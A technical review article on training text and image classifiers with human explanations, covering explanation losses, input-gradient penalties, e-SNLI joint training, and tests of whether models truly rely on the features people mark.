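# Training Classifiers on Human Explanations: Regularisation and Explainability

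## Explanations as training targets: the two questions and how to test them

Classifiers are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. In ordinary training, a classifier learns to match the label a person gave each input. Explanation supervision also trains it to match the person's reason for the label. Researchers hope this will make classifiers more accurate, especially on data unlike the training data, and lead them to base decisions on the reasons a person would use. A classifier's reasons are harder to measure than its accuracy. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) point out in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* that earlier work credited gains in accuracy to better reasons without carefully checking what those reasons were.

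*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the film review "I hate this movie" as its illustration. A person who has labelled the review negative might explain the label by writing "The reviewer says outright that they hate the film", or by highlighting the word "hate". For a photograph labelled "dog", the person could draw a box round the dog or trace its outline. Each of these is a gold explanation, the human explanation that accompanies a training example and serves as the target. The sentence is a free-text explanation. The highlighted word and the image region are rationales, parts of the input that a person marked as the reason for the label.

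A rationale can only mark parts of the input, whereas free text can add a fact from outside it. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reproduces an example from e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with written explanations, in which a race dog runs on a track in one sentence and around his yard in the other. Highlights on "track" and "yard" would show where the two sentences clash, but the annotator's explanation supplies the missing premise that people do not usually have race tracks in their yards. For images, *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) uses boxes as the targets because they take much less work to draw than outlines, though each box also includes some background.

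All these explanations answer a question about the label. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) defines an explanation as the answer a person would give to "Why does data point x have label y?" The annotator who highlights "hate" is describing the review and can't see how any classifier processes it. The classifier may not even exist yet.

### Adding the explanation to the training loss

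Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, observe that a label does not include the reasoning behind it, so a model may learn any rule that matches the training inputs to their labels. Suppose that most negative reviews in a training set happen to end in a question mark and most positive ones in an exclamation mark. A classifier can fit that set using either the words or the punctuation. The punctuation is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) treats such a dataset as ambiguous because many different models could classify it accurately, and uses explanations to choose among those models.

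The choice enters through the loss, the number that training tries to make small. In the general form that Ferreira and colleagues give, it has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters. The classification loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If it gives "negative" a probability of 0.9, the loss on this review is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is about 0.69. The explanation loss penalises disagreement with the gold explanation, and the weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much that disagreement counts. At λ = 0, training uses only the classification loss. The two terms can differ greatly in scale, so a λ that suits one dataset may have no effect, or too strong an effect, on another. Human explanations are needed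 only during training, and the classifier receives just the review at test time.

One way to build the explanation loss is to have the model output the explanation. For free text, the model generates the explanation word by word as well as the label, and the loss is the cross-entropy of the gold sentence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(e_t \mid e_1,\dots,e_{t-1},x)$$

where x is the review and e_t is the t-th word of the explanation. For highlights, an extra output predicts for each word whether a person marked it. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, describe this as multi-task learning, in which the part that labels and the part that explains have most of their parameters in common. Those common parameters are the only channel through which learning to explain can alter the labels, unless the model also reads its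 own explanation before it decides.

The other way needs no extra output. An attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output, and the explanation loss compares those scores with the human marks. Gradient methods measure how much the model's score for "negative" would change if the numbers representing "hate" changed very slightly. Penalties on input gradients are of this type. Attention methods use the weights with which the network combines information from different words. If an attention method gives the four words of the review scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the human target is 1 for "hate" and 0 for every other word, the mean absolute error is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.4. Training reduces this error by shifting weight to "hate". Some researchers soften the target with a softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into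 positive shares that sum to 1. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' version of the example, "hate" then has a target of about 0.475 and each other word about 0.175.

The attribution method used in the loss is the guided attribution, and any other method is non-guided. A guided attribution must be differentiable, so that its gradients can be used to update the parameters, and fast enough to run at every training step. Many methods don't meet these requirements but can still be used for later analysis. Methods also differ in how much of the network they cover. Top-layer attention is a local measure because it uses only one layer. Attention rollout is a global measure that multiplies attention weights through successive layers.

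### Generalisation and reliance

A classifier with enough parameters can fit chance patterns in its training set as well as the general pattern, and even memorise individual reviews. This is called overfitting, and it shows when the error on the training reviews keeps falling while the error on new ones rises. Regularisation is anything in training that limits how closely a model fits its training data, so that it generalises better.

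An explanation loss can act as a regulariser, and *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) formalises this idea. It defines an explanation as a function g(h, x) of a model h and an input x, and represents prior knowledge as a set C(x) of acceptable explanations. The loss penalises models according to how far they are from satisfying g(h, x) ∈ C(x), so training favours a smaller set of models than the labels alone would allow. Hase and Bansal make a similar argument using Bayes' rule, under which the probability of the parameters given the data is proportional to p(Y | X, θ) p(θ). The labels Y enter through the first factor, while a regulariser enters through the prior p(θ), which expresses which parameters are likely before the labels are seen. Their toy case suggests that the difference between a target and a prior can be small. When a student fits a straight line to noisy points,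 a teacher can produce any slope by adding one point with a well-chosen label or by changing the student's prior over slopes. Hase and Bansal leave open how far this applies to language models.

Neither account requires the constraint to reflect good reasons. Requiring the classifier to attend to "movie" also rules out some models and makes memorising harder, so even a useless explanation could improve accuracy on new reviews.

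Researchers measure generalisation in two settings. In-distribution testing uses unseen reviews from the same source as the training set. Out-of-distribution testing uses data from another source, such as restaurant reviews, or data with different correlations, such as film reviews in which the positive ones now end in question marks. A classifier that relies on punctuation would score very well in-distribution and fail badly on the film reviews with reversed punctuation. Out-of-distribution accuracy is therefore the better indicator of whether a model avoids a spurious feature, though it gives little information about what the model uses instead.

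*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. When gold explanations are available, researchers usually score plausibility as agreement with the human marks. An explanation that highlights "hate" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier actually relied on the question mark. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

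Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot grade faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already knew how the model decided would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write faithful explanations to use as training data. In explanation supervision, people produce the gold explanations, so a loss that rewards agreement with them rewards plausibility. High agreement after training shows that the optimisation worked, but it does not show how faithful the explanations are, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider a matter of degree.

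The generalisation question is whether the extra target makes the classifier more accurate on new data, and the reliance question is whether its decision then depends on what the explanation cites. Better accuracy does not establish reliance, most simply because, as noted above, a constraint can reduce overfitting whatever its content. Each of the two training routes also adds a way for the model to match the explanations while still deciding as before.

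Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) warn in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a large model trained on written explanations might learn to label and to explain equally well without relying on shared information for the two. For example, it could label the review by its question mark but write a fluent sentence about "hate". The paper quotes the developers of one such model, a version of the text-generating network T5, who acknowledged that it could just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

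A model trained to match human attributions may learn to produce the right attributions without changing which inputs it relies on. By the top layer of a network, the position for "hate" also contains information from the other words and the punctuation, so the model can put all its top-layer attention there and still be using the question mark. Ferreira and colleagues call this hacking the explanation loss. A global attribution method makes this harder because it follows information through more of the network. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) raises the same concern for images, where training towards boxes and outlines may improve how the explanation looks without improving the decision process.

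A model can also come to rely more on the words annotators marked without becoming more accurate, and its accuracy can even fall. "Hate" usually indicates a negative review, but it is misleading in "I hate how much I loved this movie". Annotators also miss useful words, and a model that ignores all unmarked words loses that evidence.

### Three tests

The random-explanation control tests whether the content of the explanations matters. The experimenter repeats the training with irrelevant explanations in place of the human ones and changes nothing else. Herrewijnen and colleagues count the words that people marked in each training text and pick the same number at random from the unmarked words. For the four-word review, the target becomes "I", "this" or "movie". If people marked most of the words in a text, all the unmarked words become the target. With free-text explanations, an experimenter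 could pair each review with an explanation that someone wrote for a different review.

The comparison needs a third classifier, trained without an explanation loss. If training on random and human explanations improves accuracy over this baseline by the same amount, the gain does not depend on the explanations' content, and regularisation is the more likely cause. If human explanations improve accuracy more than random ones, content matters for accuracy. However, random words that systematically avoid "hate" may steer a model away from the evidence, so human explanations could do better only because the random ones did harm. Comparing the random-explanation classifier with the baseline helps detect this. Even a clear accuracy gain from human explanations would not show whether the classifier relies on the words people chose.

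To test whether reliance changed or only the trained measure did, the experimenter applies a non-guided attribution method, one that played no part in training, to the finished classifier and to a classifier trained without explanations. A common score for agreement with the human marks is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, with 0.5 being chance. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a rise in the guided score is necessary but not sufficient for claiming greater reliance. If the guided score rises and the non-guided scores don't, the loss has probably been hacked. If they all rise, the case for a real change is much stronger.

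Evidence from attribution methods is not conclusive, because these methods are approximations too. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, note that different methods tend to give different results for the same input. A method may also miss small changes in how a model decides. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen with SHAP, which they use to estimate a word's contribution from how the output changes when words are included or left out.

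The most direct way to test reliance is to change the input or the explanation and see whether the label changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a set of text datasets with human rationales, defines two measures for this. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the rationale being tested, which in this benchmark is the one the model provides.

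$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's confidence when we remove the rationale, and sufficiency is the drop when we keep only the rationale. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on "I hate this movie", 0.55 on "I this movie" and 0.90 on "hate" alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both suggest that the classifier relies on "hate". The same scores, computed on the words that a person marked, measure whether the model relies on the human's evidence.

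These numbers can mislead because deleting words can leave unnatural text. Kamp and colleagues warn that fragments such as "I this movie" are themselves out-of-distribution, so the model may be reacting to the damage. Deleting an equal number of random words gives a baseline for this effect. Replacing "hate" with "love" avoids the problem, since the sentence stays natural and a model that relies on the word should change its label. Deletion can also understate how much a model relies on a word if the remaining text contains similar evidence. In one review in Wiegreffe and Marasović, the reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then declines to waste any more words on it. A reader would still guess that the review is negative without those two words, so a small drop after deleting them would not show that the model had ignored them.

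An experimenter can edit a written explanation to see whether the label changes, but only where the label comes after the explanation. This is possible in a pipeline, where one model writes the explanation and a second reads it and chooses the label. If a single model writes the label first, editing the explanation cannot change the label. For models that produce both together, Wiegreffe and colleagues propose indirect tests. One adds increasing random noise to the numbers that represent the input and checks whether the label and the explanation deteriorate at similar noise levels. If one stays stable while the other deteriorates sharply, the processes that produce them cannot be strongly linked. The other test removes the input words that matter most for the label and checks whether the explanation gets worse, then removes the words that matter most for the explanation and checks the label.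 A model could pass both tests and still give unfaithful explanations, for instance if labelling and explaining used the same words in different ways.

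## Penalising reliance on features that people marked irrelevant

An early way to train on human marks used no attribution method at all. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had one annotator highlight the telling phrases in 1,800 film reviews, between eight and nine per review on average. For each phrase they made a copy of the review without it, and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy. Their classifier was a support vector machine, here a linear model that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. If x lists the words of a positive review, v lists those of the copy and w holds the classifier's weights, the extra constraint is

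$$w\cdot x - w\cdot v \ge \mu$$

The only difference between x and v is the deleted phrase, so its words must together add at least μ to the score for "positive". Training may break this constraint, but doing so adds a penalty to the objective.

With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on 200 unseen ones rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With highlights on only half the training reviews, it reached 91.7%. Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews without the highlighted phrases, which lowered accuracy, and on the phrases alone, which lowered it further, so the annotator had found much of the evidence but far from all of it. None of these comparisons involved deleting random phrases, so some of the gain could come from extra constraints of any kind. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) replaced the constraint with a probabilistic model of how an annotator chooses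 what to highlight.

Deletion suits text better than images. Zaidan and colleagues give the example of a person who marks the crossing lines in an 8 to distinguish it from a 0. Turning those pixels white would remove the evidence but also create new shapes. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) leave the input unchanged and penalise the input gradient instead. They also have people mark what the classifier should ignore, rather than the evidence it should use.

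### The gradient penalty

Their loss has three terms:

$$L = -\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The label y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class of example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k for that example. The last term is weight decay, a standard regulariser that pulls every parameter towards zero.

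The middle term is the explanation loss, with λ₁ in place of λ. The mask A_nd is 1 if someone has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so only marked features contribute to the sum. For each marked feature, the term squares the gradient of the log probabilities summed over all classes. A gradient of 0.2 adds four times as much to the loss as a gradient of 0.1, and the sign makes no difference. Ross and colleagues used log probabilities because they worked best in practice, and summed over classes because the results were slightly more stable.

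The penalty applies to irrelevant features because their gradients should always be zero. Relevant features have no such fixed target, because their gradients should often be small for inputs far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be elsewhere.

A mask of all zeros removes the explanation loss, while a mask of all ones makes it penalise the network's sensitivity to every feature. Ross and colleagues cite work from 1992 in which a penalty of this kind improved generalisation by itself.

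Researchers would normally choose the λ₁ that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but a network that relies on a spurious feature will also score well if those data contain it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are of similar size, which in most of their experiments meant 1,000. If λ₁ is much larger, the labels have little effect on training and accuracy falls to chance.

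### Experiments with planted features

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on a small network with two hidden layers. Their toy images have 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. In class 1, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true. Either rule is enough to classify the images, so accuracy cannot show which one the network uses. Each time the researchers retrained the network without the penalty, the gradients indicated that it relied on the corners. LIME, which perturbs an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output, gave the same result.

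When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the large gradients moved to the top row. This required marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, though 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. At many settings in between, the network used both rules. The evidence for the switch comes from the same attributions that the penalty was training, so the network could have lowered the penalty while still using the corners.

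Two other experiments changed the test data and so measured reliance directly. In the first, Ross and colleagues added four measurements of iris flowers to 30 features from a breast cancer dataset, matching them so that the species of flower revealed the diagnosis. The unpenalised network averaged 92% accuracy on test data that included the flower measurements and 81% once the researchers removed them. With the penalty on those four features, accuracy was almost identical whether or not the test data included them.

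The second was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square depends on the digit, with a value of 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7. In the test images, the shade is random. The unpenalised network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in testing, and in one case misclassified a 7 as a 3 because of the square. When the mask marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for this network on digits without decoys. A network that still relied heavily on the shade could not have reached that accuracy.

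The text experiment did not use human marks. Ross and colleagues first trained the network without a penalty to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then trained a series of networks, each with a penalty on the words that had the largest gradients in the networks before it. Accuracy mostly stayed high in training but was unstable in testing. On Decoy MNIST, the same procedure restored normal accuracy after one round, so no person had to draw the mask that covers the squares.

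Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of penalty on text in *Interpretations are Useful*. They inserted the word "text" into positive training sentences from film reviews and "video" into negative ones. On test sentences without this pattern, an ordinary network reached 56.6% accuracy, while one penalised for assigning importance to the inserted words reached 75.4%. When the words that indicated the label were "he" and "she" instead, the penalty raised accuracy from 64.2% to 78.0%. They measured importance by contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the part due to chosen features and the remainder.

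Rieger and colleagues also retested the gradient penalty on images. On Decoy MNIST, it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%. On digits whose colour indicated the class in training but was misleading in testing, accuracy was 0.2% with and without the penalty. A mask can separate a grey square from a digit, but it can't separate colour from shape because they occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues' own penalty, which discouraged the network from using single pixels in isolation, reached 31.0% on the coloured digits.

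The gradient penalty worsened results on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign photographs contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did. For test photographs without patches, the probability that the network ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one fell from 0.87 to 0.75 with the penalty. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and try few settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the drop. The same loss has failed on chest X-rays.

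### A linear model, where the penalty changes the reason

Logistic regression shows why the penalty can work. The model computes a score, the logit z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and converts it into a probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that the label is positive. Suppose the two features are always equal in training, either both 1 or both −1, but only x₁ will still predict the label after training. Then z = (w₁ + w₂)x₁ on every training example, so the classification loss depends only on the sum of the weights. If 88% of the examples at (1, 1) are positive and 88% of those at (−1, −1) are negative, the best sum is about 2, because a logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. Weights (w₁, w₂) of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) therefore fit the training data equally well.

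Now mark x₂ as irrelevant. With two classes, the gradient inside the explanation loss works out as

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log\sigma(z)+\log(1-\sigma(z))\big] = (1-2\sigma(z))\,w_2$$

Weights with the same sum give the same σ(z) on every training example, so the penalty for these weights is proportional to w₂². It is lowest at w₂ = 0, so it selects (2, 0).

Weight decay alone would lead to a different solution. Its penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 2² + 0² = 4 for (2, 0), so minimising it splits the weight evenly. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross reports a similar split in a neural network. Either of two features was enough to separate the classes, and the network tended to learn a diagonal boundary that used both.

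The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) give identical predictions on new data in which the two features agree, but different ones when the features disagree. On the test input (1, −1), the weights (1, 1) give a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5, while (2, 0) gives a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. If the annotator had wrongly marked x₁ as irrelevant, the penalty would have made the model rely on x₂ instead, with weights (0, 2), a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.12.

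In this model, regularisation changes the reason for the decision. The gradient of the logit is (w₁, w₂) at every input, so it describes the model completely. If w₂ is zero, no change to x₂ can affect the output.

### A deep network, where the gradient can mislead

Ross and colleagues start from the premise that if explanations describe a model's behaviour faithfully, constraining the explanations should change that behaviour. They call input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model", and a gradient does faithfully describe the model's slope at one input. In a deep network, however, the slope varies from input to input, and the loss constrains it only at the training examples.

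A curved function is enough to defeat that check. Replace the linear logit with

$$z = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(3x_2 - x_2^3)$$

The second part equals 1 at x₂ = 1 and −1 at x₂ = −1, so the function fits the training data as well as before. Its slope in x₂ is (3 − 3x₂²)/2, which is zero at both of those values. The explanation loss is therefore exactly zero, although flipping x₂ from 1 to −1 still moves the logit by 2. A function that ignores x₁ altogether passes too:

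| Logit | At (1, 1) | At (−1, −1) | Penalty per training example, before λ₁ | At (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | −2 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 2x₁ | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ + (3x₂ − x₂³)/2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3x₂ − x₂³ | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Changing x₂ and observing the logit would expose the problem, but checking the gradient on the test input would not, because the slope in x₂ is zero there as well. A loss on top-layer attention can similarly miss the use of irrelevant features in the layers below.

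A model can still rely on an irrelevant feature after training with a penalty on its gradient with respect to that feature. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to classify points in a plane and penalised its gradient along the vertical axis. The boundary between classes was vertical near the training points, as intended, but curved elsewhere, so the predicted class still depended on height. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also prove a related result for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Even if the gradient is exactly zero at every training point, the output varies with the irrelevant feature unless the distribution strongly favours smooth functions. That much smoothing can also stop a model from learning the pattern it needs.

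Heo and colleagues built a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image and swaps sides with the digit at random. An ordinary network scored 15.1%, and one trained with the gradient penalty scored 72.5%. The score rose to 96.9% when they combined the penalty with training that kept predictions correct while the decoy pixels varied over a whole range of values.

Their gradient measurements help explain the gap. With the penalty alone, the typical gradient over the decoy half of a training image was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient over the digit. The network had lowered its explanation loss partly by becoming less sensitive to the whole image, including the digit it was supposed to use. Some of its errors may come from that lost sensitivity and some from continued reliance on the decoy, but accuracy cannot show how many come from each.

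### Fewer allowed models, fewer labels

How much a constraint improves accuracy depends partly on how much it shrinks the set of models that training can choose from. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* measures the size of this set, H, by its Rademacher complexity, R_n(H), which is the average score of the best model in H at matching n random labels of +1 and −1. If models in H can match random labels well, more real labels are needed before training accuracy reliably indicates accuracy on new data.

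Let φ(h, x) be the explanation loss of model h on input x, and let H_τ be the set of models whose average explanation loss is at most τ. Training uses n labelled examples and k examples with explanations. From the models with an average explanation loss of at most τ on those k examples, it picks the one with the fewest errors on the labelled data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this model on new data satisfies

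$$\text{err}(h) \le \text{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}) + 2R_n(H_{\tau+\varepsilon_k}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here ε_k allows for the uncertainty in judging explanations from only k examples, and h* is the most accurate model within the tighter limit τ − ε_k. Without explanations, the bound would contain the error of the best model in H and the complexity of H. The constraint reduces the complexity term but may raise the error term if it also excludes good models.

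For linear models the saving has a formula. Assume that inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a unit sphere in d dimensions, that the weight vector has length at most B, and that the explanation requires it to lie within an angle τ of some reference vector. Then

$$R_n(H_\tau) \le \frac{B}{\sqrt n}\Big(p\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}\Big), \qquad p = \operatorname{erf}\Big(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt 2}\Big)$$

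where erf is the standard error function. The usual bound without the constraint is B/√n, so the bracket is the saving. With d = 1,000 and τ = 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, p is close to 1 and the bracket is about 0.10. Because the bound falls with the square root of n, this complexity term reaches any given level with about a hundredth of the labels. The last term of the error bound does not shrink in the same way, and the advantage fades as labels become plentiful. It also depends on the data. If the inputs cluster along the reference vector instead of spreading out, the constraint adds little to what the inputs already reveal.

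Ross and colleagues had found a similarly large reduction in the number of examples needed on their toy images. When they penalised every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. The effect of a constraint depends on which models it leaves as well as how many. Penalising only the corners lowered accuracy when examples were scarce, perhaps because the remaining rule was harder to learn.

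None of this guarantees that a model relies on the same features as people do. The bound covers new data from the same source as the training data. In the two-feature example, marking x₁ irrelevant shrinks the set of models as much as marking x₂ irrelevant, and either mark leaves one model that fits. The two marks are therefore equally useful under the theory, although they lead to opposite decisions on (1, −1). The reference vector can come from a person, another model or a crude rule, and the proof allows it to be wrong. The paper also covers explanations that are unrelated from one input to the next. A model cannot learn to satisfy those on new inputs, but they still shrink the set of models and so reduce the number of labels needed.

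The theorem for neural networks does not close the gap that Heo and colleagues found. It covers two-layer networks and assumes that the gradient stays within τ of the reference almost everywhere, which rules out curves like the one above. With m hidden units and a total output weight of at most B, it improves on the standard bound only if τ is below 2B/(3m).

In an experiment without that assumption, the same paper trained models to reproduce the output of a randomly generated two-layer network, given its exact gradients at 20 points. A simple penalty on the gradient mismatch, similar to that of Ross and colleagues, did not make the gradients match well on new inputs. The paper's own algorithm, which alternates between fitting the labels and moving towards models that satisfy the constraint, matched them best. Self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data,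 achieved a similar prediction error without using explanations.

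## Written explanations as a second output: effects on accuracy and internal representations

Researchers can't directly compare a written explanation with a gradient, so they usually train the model to write explanations like the human ones. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset for this that later work has used repeatedly. It builds on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair consists of a premise, taken from a photo caption, and a hypothesis. The classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral").

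### How people wrote the explanations

Camburu and colleagues recruited 6,325 annotators online and showed them sentence pairs with their correct labels. The annotators highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a sentence using at least half of them. The sentence also had to contain words they had not highlighted, because a good explanation should link the key words. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", one annotator wrote "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed". Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three.

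Some annotators used templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". This template fits any neutral pair, so it gives no information beyond the label. Camburu and colleagues searched for such templates and collected new explanations for the 11% of cases that matched. They also graded a sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and found that about 10% were wrong. The error rate was about 20% for entailment, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

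SNLI also has well-known spurious features. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses, and a classifier that never sees the premise can reach 67% accuracy. Camburu and colleagues trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to label pairs and one to explain them. On the first 100 test pairs, the labelling network got 66 labels right, while the explaining network got 6.83 explanations right, counting partial credit. They concluded that spurious features are much less useful for explaining than for labelling. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because guessing gets a third of the labels right and almost no explanations. But it suggests that an explanation loss rewards a model for keeping information about the premise that it often doesn't need for labelling.

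### One encoding, two outputs

The joint model uses a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, to turn the premise into a list of 4,096 numbers, u, and the hypothesis into another, v. It then combines them into a single encoding:

$$f = [\,u,\; v,\; |u-v|,\; u\odot v\,]$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A small classifier, the label head, computes the label from f. A second recurrent network, the explanation head, writes the explanation from f, one word at a time. It also receives the label as its first word. In training this is the correct label, and in testing it is the one that the label head has just predicted. The explanation can therefore depend on the label, but the label cannot depend on the written explanation.

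Camburu and colleagues weighted the two losses by α and 1 − α and chose α = 0.6, which corresponds to λ = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 in the general form of the loss. The explanation loss is much larger than the label loss because it adds up the losses of all the words. The finished model's average explanation loss was about 2.4 per word, or about 28 for a twelve-word explanation. The label loss is only 0.17 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.84.

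The explanation loss can change the labels only through the encoder that the two heads share. If h is the encoding and θ_E stands for the encoder's parameters, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_E} = \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}}{\partial h} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}}{\partial h}\right)\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta_E}$$

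Each training step adjusts the encoder to reduce the combined loss from the two heads. Suppose "empty-handed" alone is enough for the label head to detect the contradiction above. The classification loss then does little to keep "stick" in the encoding, but the explanation loss does, because the explanation head has to produce that word. Once "stick" is in the encoding, the label head can use it too, though whether it does depends on the rest of training.

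### Accuracy and transfer

Joint training left accuracy on SNLI unchanged. Over five runs, Camburu and colleagues measured an average of 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points between runs. They had chosen α and the size of the explanation head to maximise validation accuracy, so a poor choice of weight is unlikely to explain the lack of a gain.

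They then tested whether the encoder was useful for ten other tasks by freezing it and training simple classifiers on its sentence encodings. Generating any text might change an encoder, so they added a second baseline whose extra output reproduced the premise and hypothesis instead of an explanation. They also tested the trained models, without further training, on two other inference datasets, SICK-E and MultiNLI.

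| Test | Labels only | Labels and input sentences | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, accuracy | 84.01 | – | 83.96 |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 78.18 | 75.94 | 77.76 |
| Subjective or objective, accuracy | 92.46 | 91.72 | 92.14 |
| Opinion polarity, accuracy | 88.46 | 88.16 | 88.78 |
| Sentence similarity, rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| SICK-E without further training, accuracy | 53.27 | 52.90 | 53.54 |
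| MultiNLI without further training, accuracy | 57.00 | 55.38 | 57.16 |

Compared with labels alone, explanations improved results by a statistically significant amount on four of the ten transfer tasks and significantly worsened them on one, the subjectivity task. Reproducing the input sentences made results significantly worse on six tasks and better on two. Three of the four gains from explanations came on tasks that involve comparing the meanings of two sentences, as the explanations in e-SNLI do. All the gains were small, and the differences on the two other inference datasets were well within the variation between runs.

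The explanation loss therefore changed the encoder, and the second baseline makes it unlikely that generating text was the only cause. That baseline is weaker than a random-explanation control, because copying a sentence is a different task from explaining a label. Training on explanations written for other pairs would have kept the task the same and removed only the explanations' relevance to the pair.

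### Two heads that share an encoding but not a reason

A small example shows how a model can learn to explain perfectly without its labels depending on what the explanation cites. Take film reviews in which every negative one contains "hate" and ends in a question mark, and every positive one contains "love" and ends in an exclamation mark. Suppose the encoder has learned two numbers. The first, h₁, is −1 for a question mark and 1 for an exclamation mark. The second, h₂, is −1 for "hate" and 1 for "love". The label head uses only h₁ and the explanation head uses only h₂:

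$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma(10h_1), \qquad P(\text{"The reviewer loves the film"}) = \sigma(10h_2)$$

The only other explanation is "The reviewer hates the film". On every training review, h₁ and h₂ both match the label, so each loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.00005. Replacing 10 with larger numbers brings both losses as close to zero as we like.

| Encoding (h₁, h₂) | Where it comes from | Label | Explanation |
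|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | "I hate this movie?" | negative | The reviewer hates the film |
| (−1, 1) | The same encoding with h₂ changed by hand | negative | The reviewer loves the film |
| (1, −1) | "I hate this movie!" | positive | The reviewer hates the film |

Changing h₂ reverses the explanation but never affects the label. The model has learned all it could about "hate" and "love" from the gold explanations, but it still labels by punctuation.

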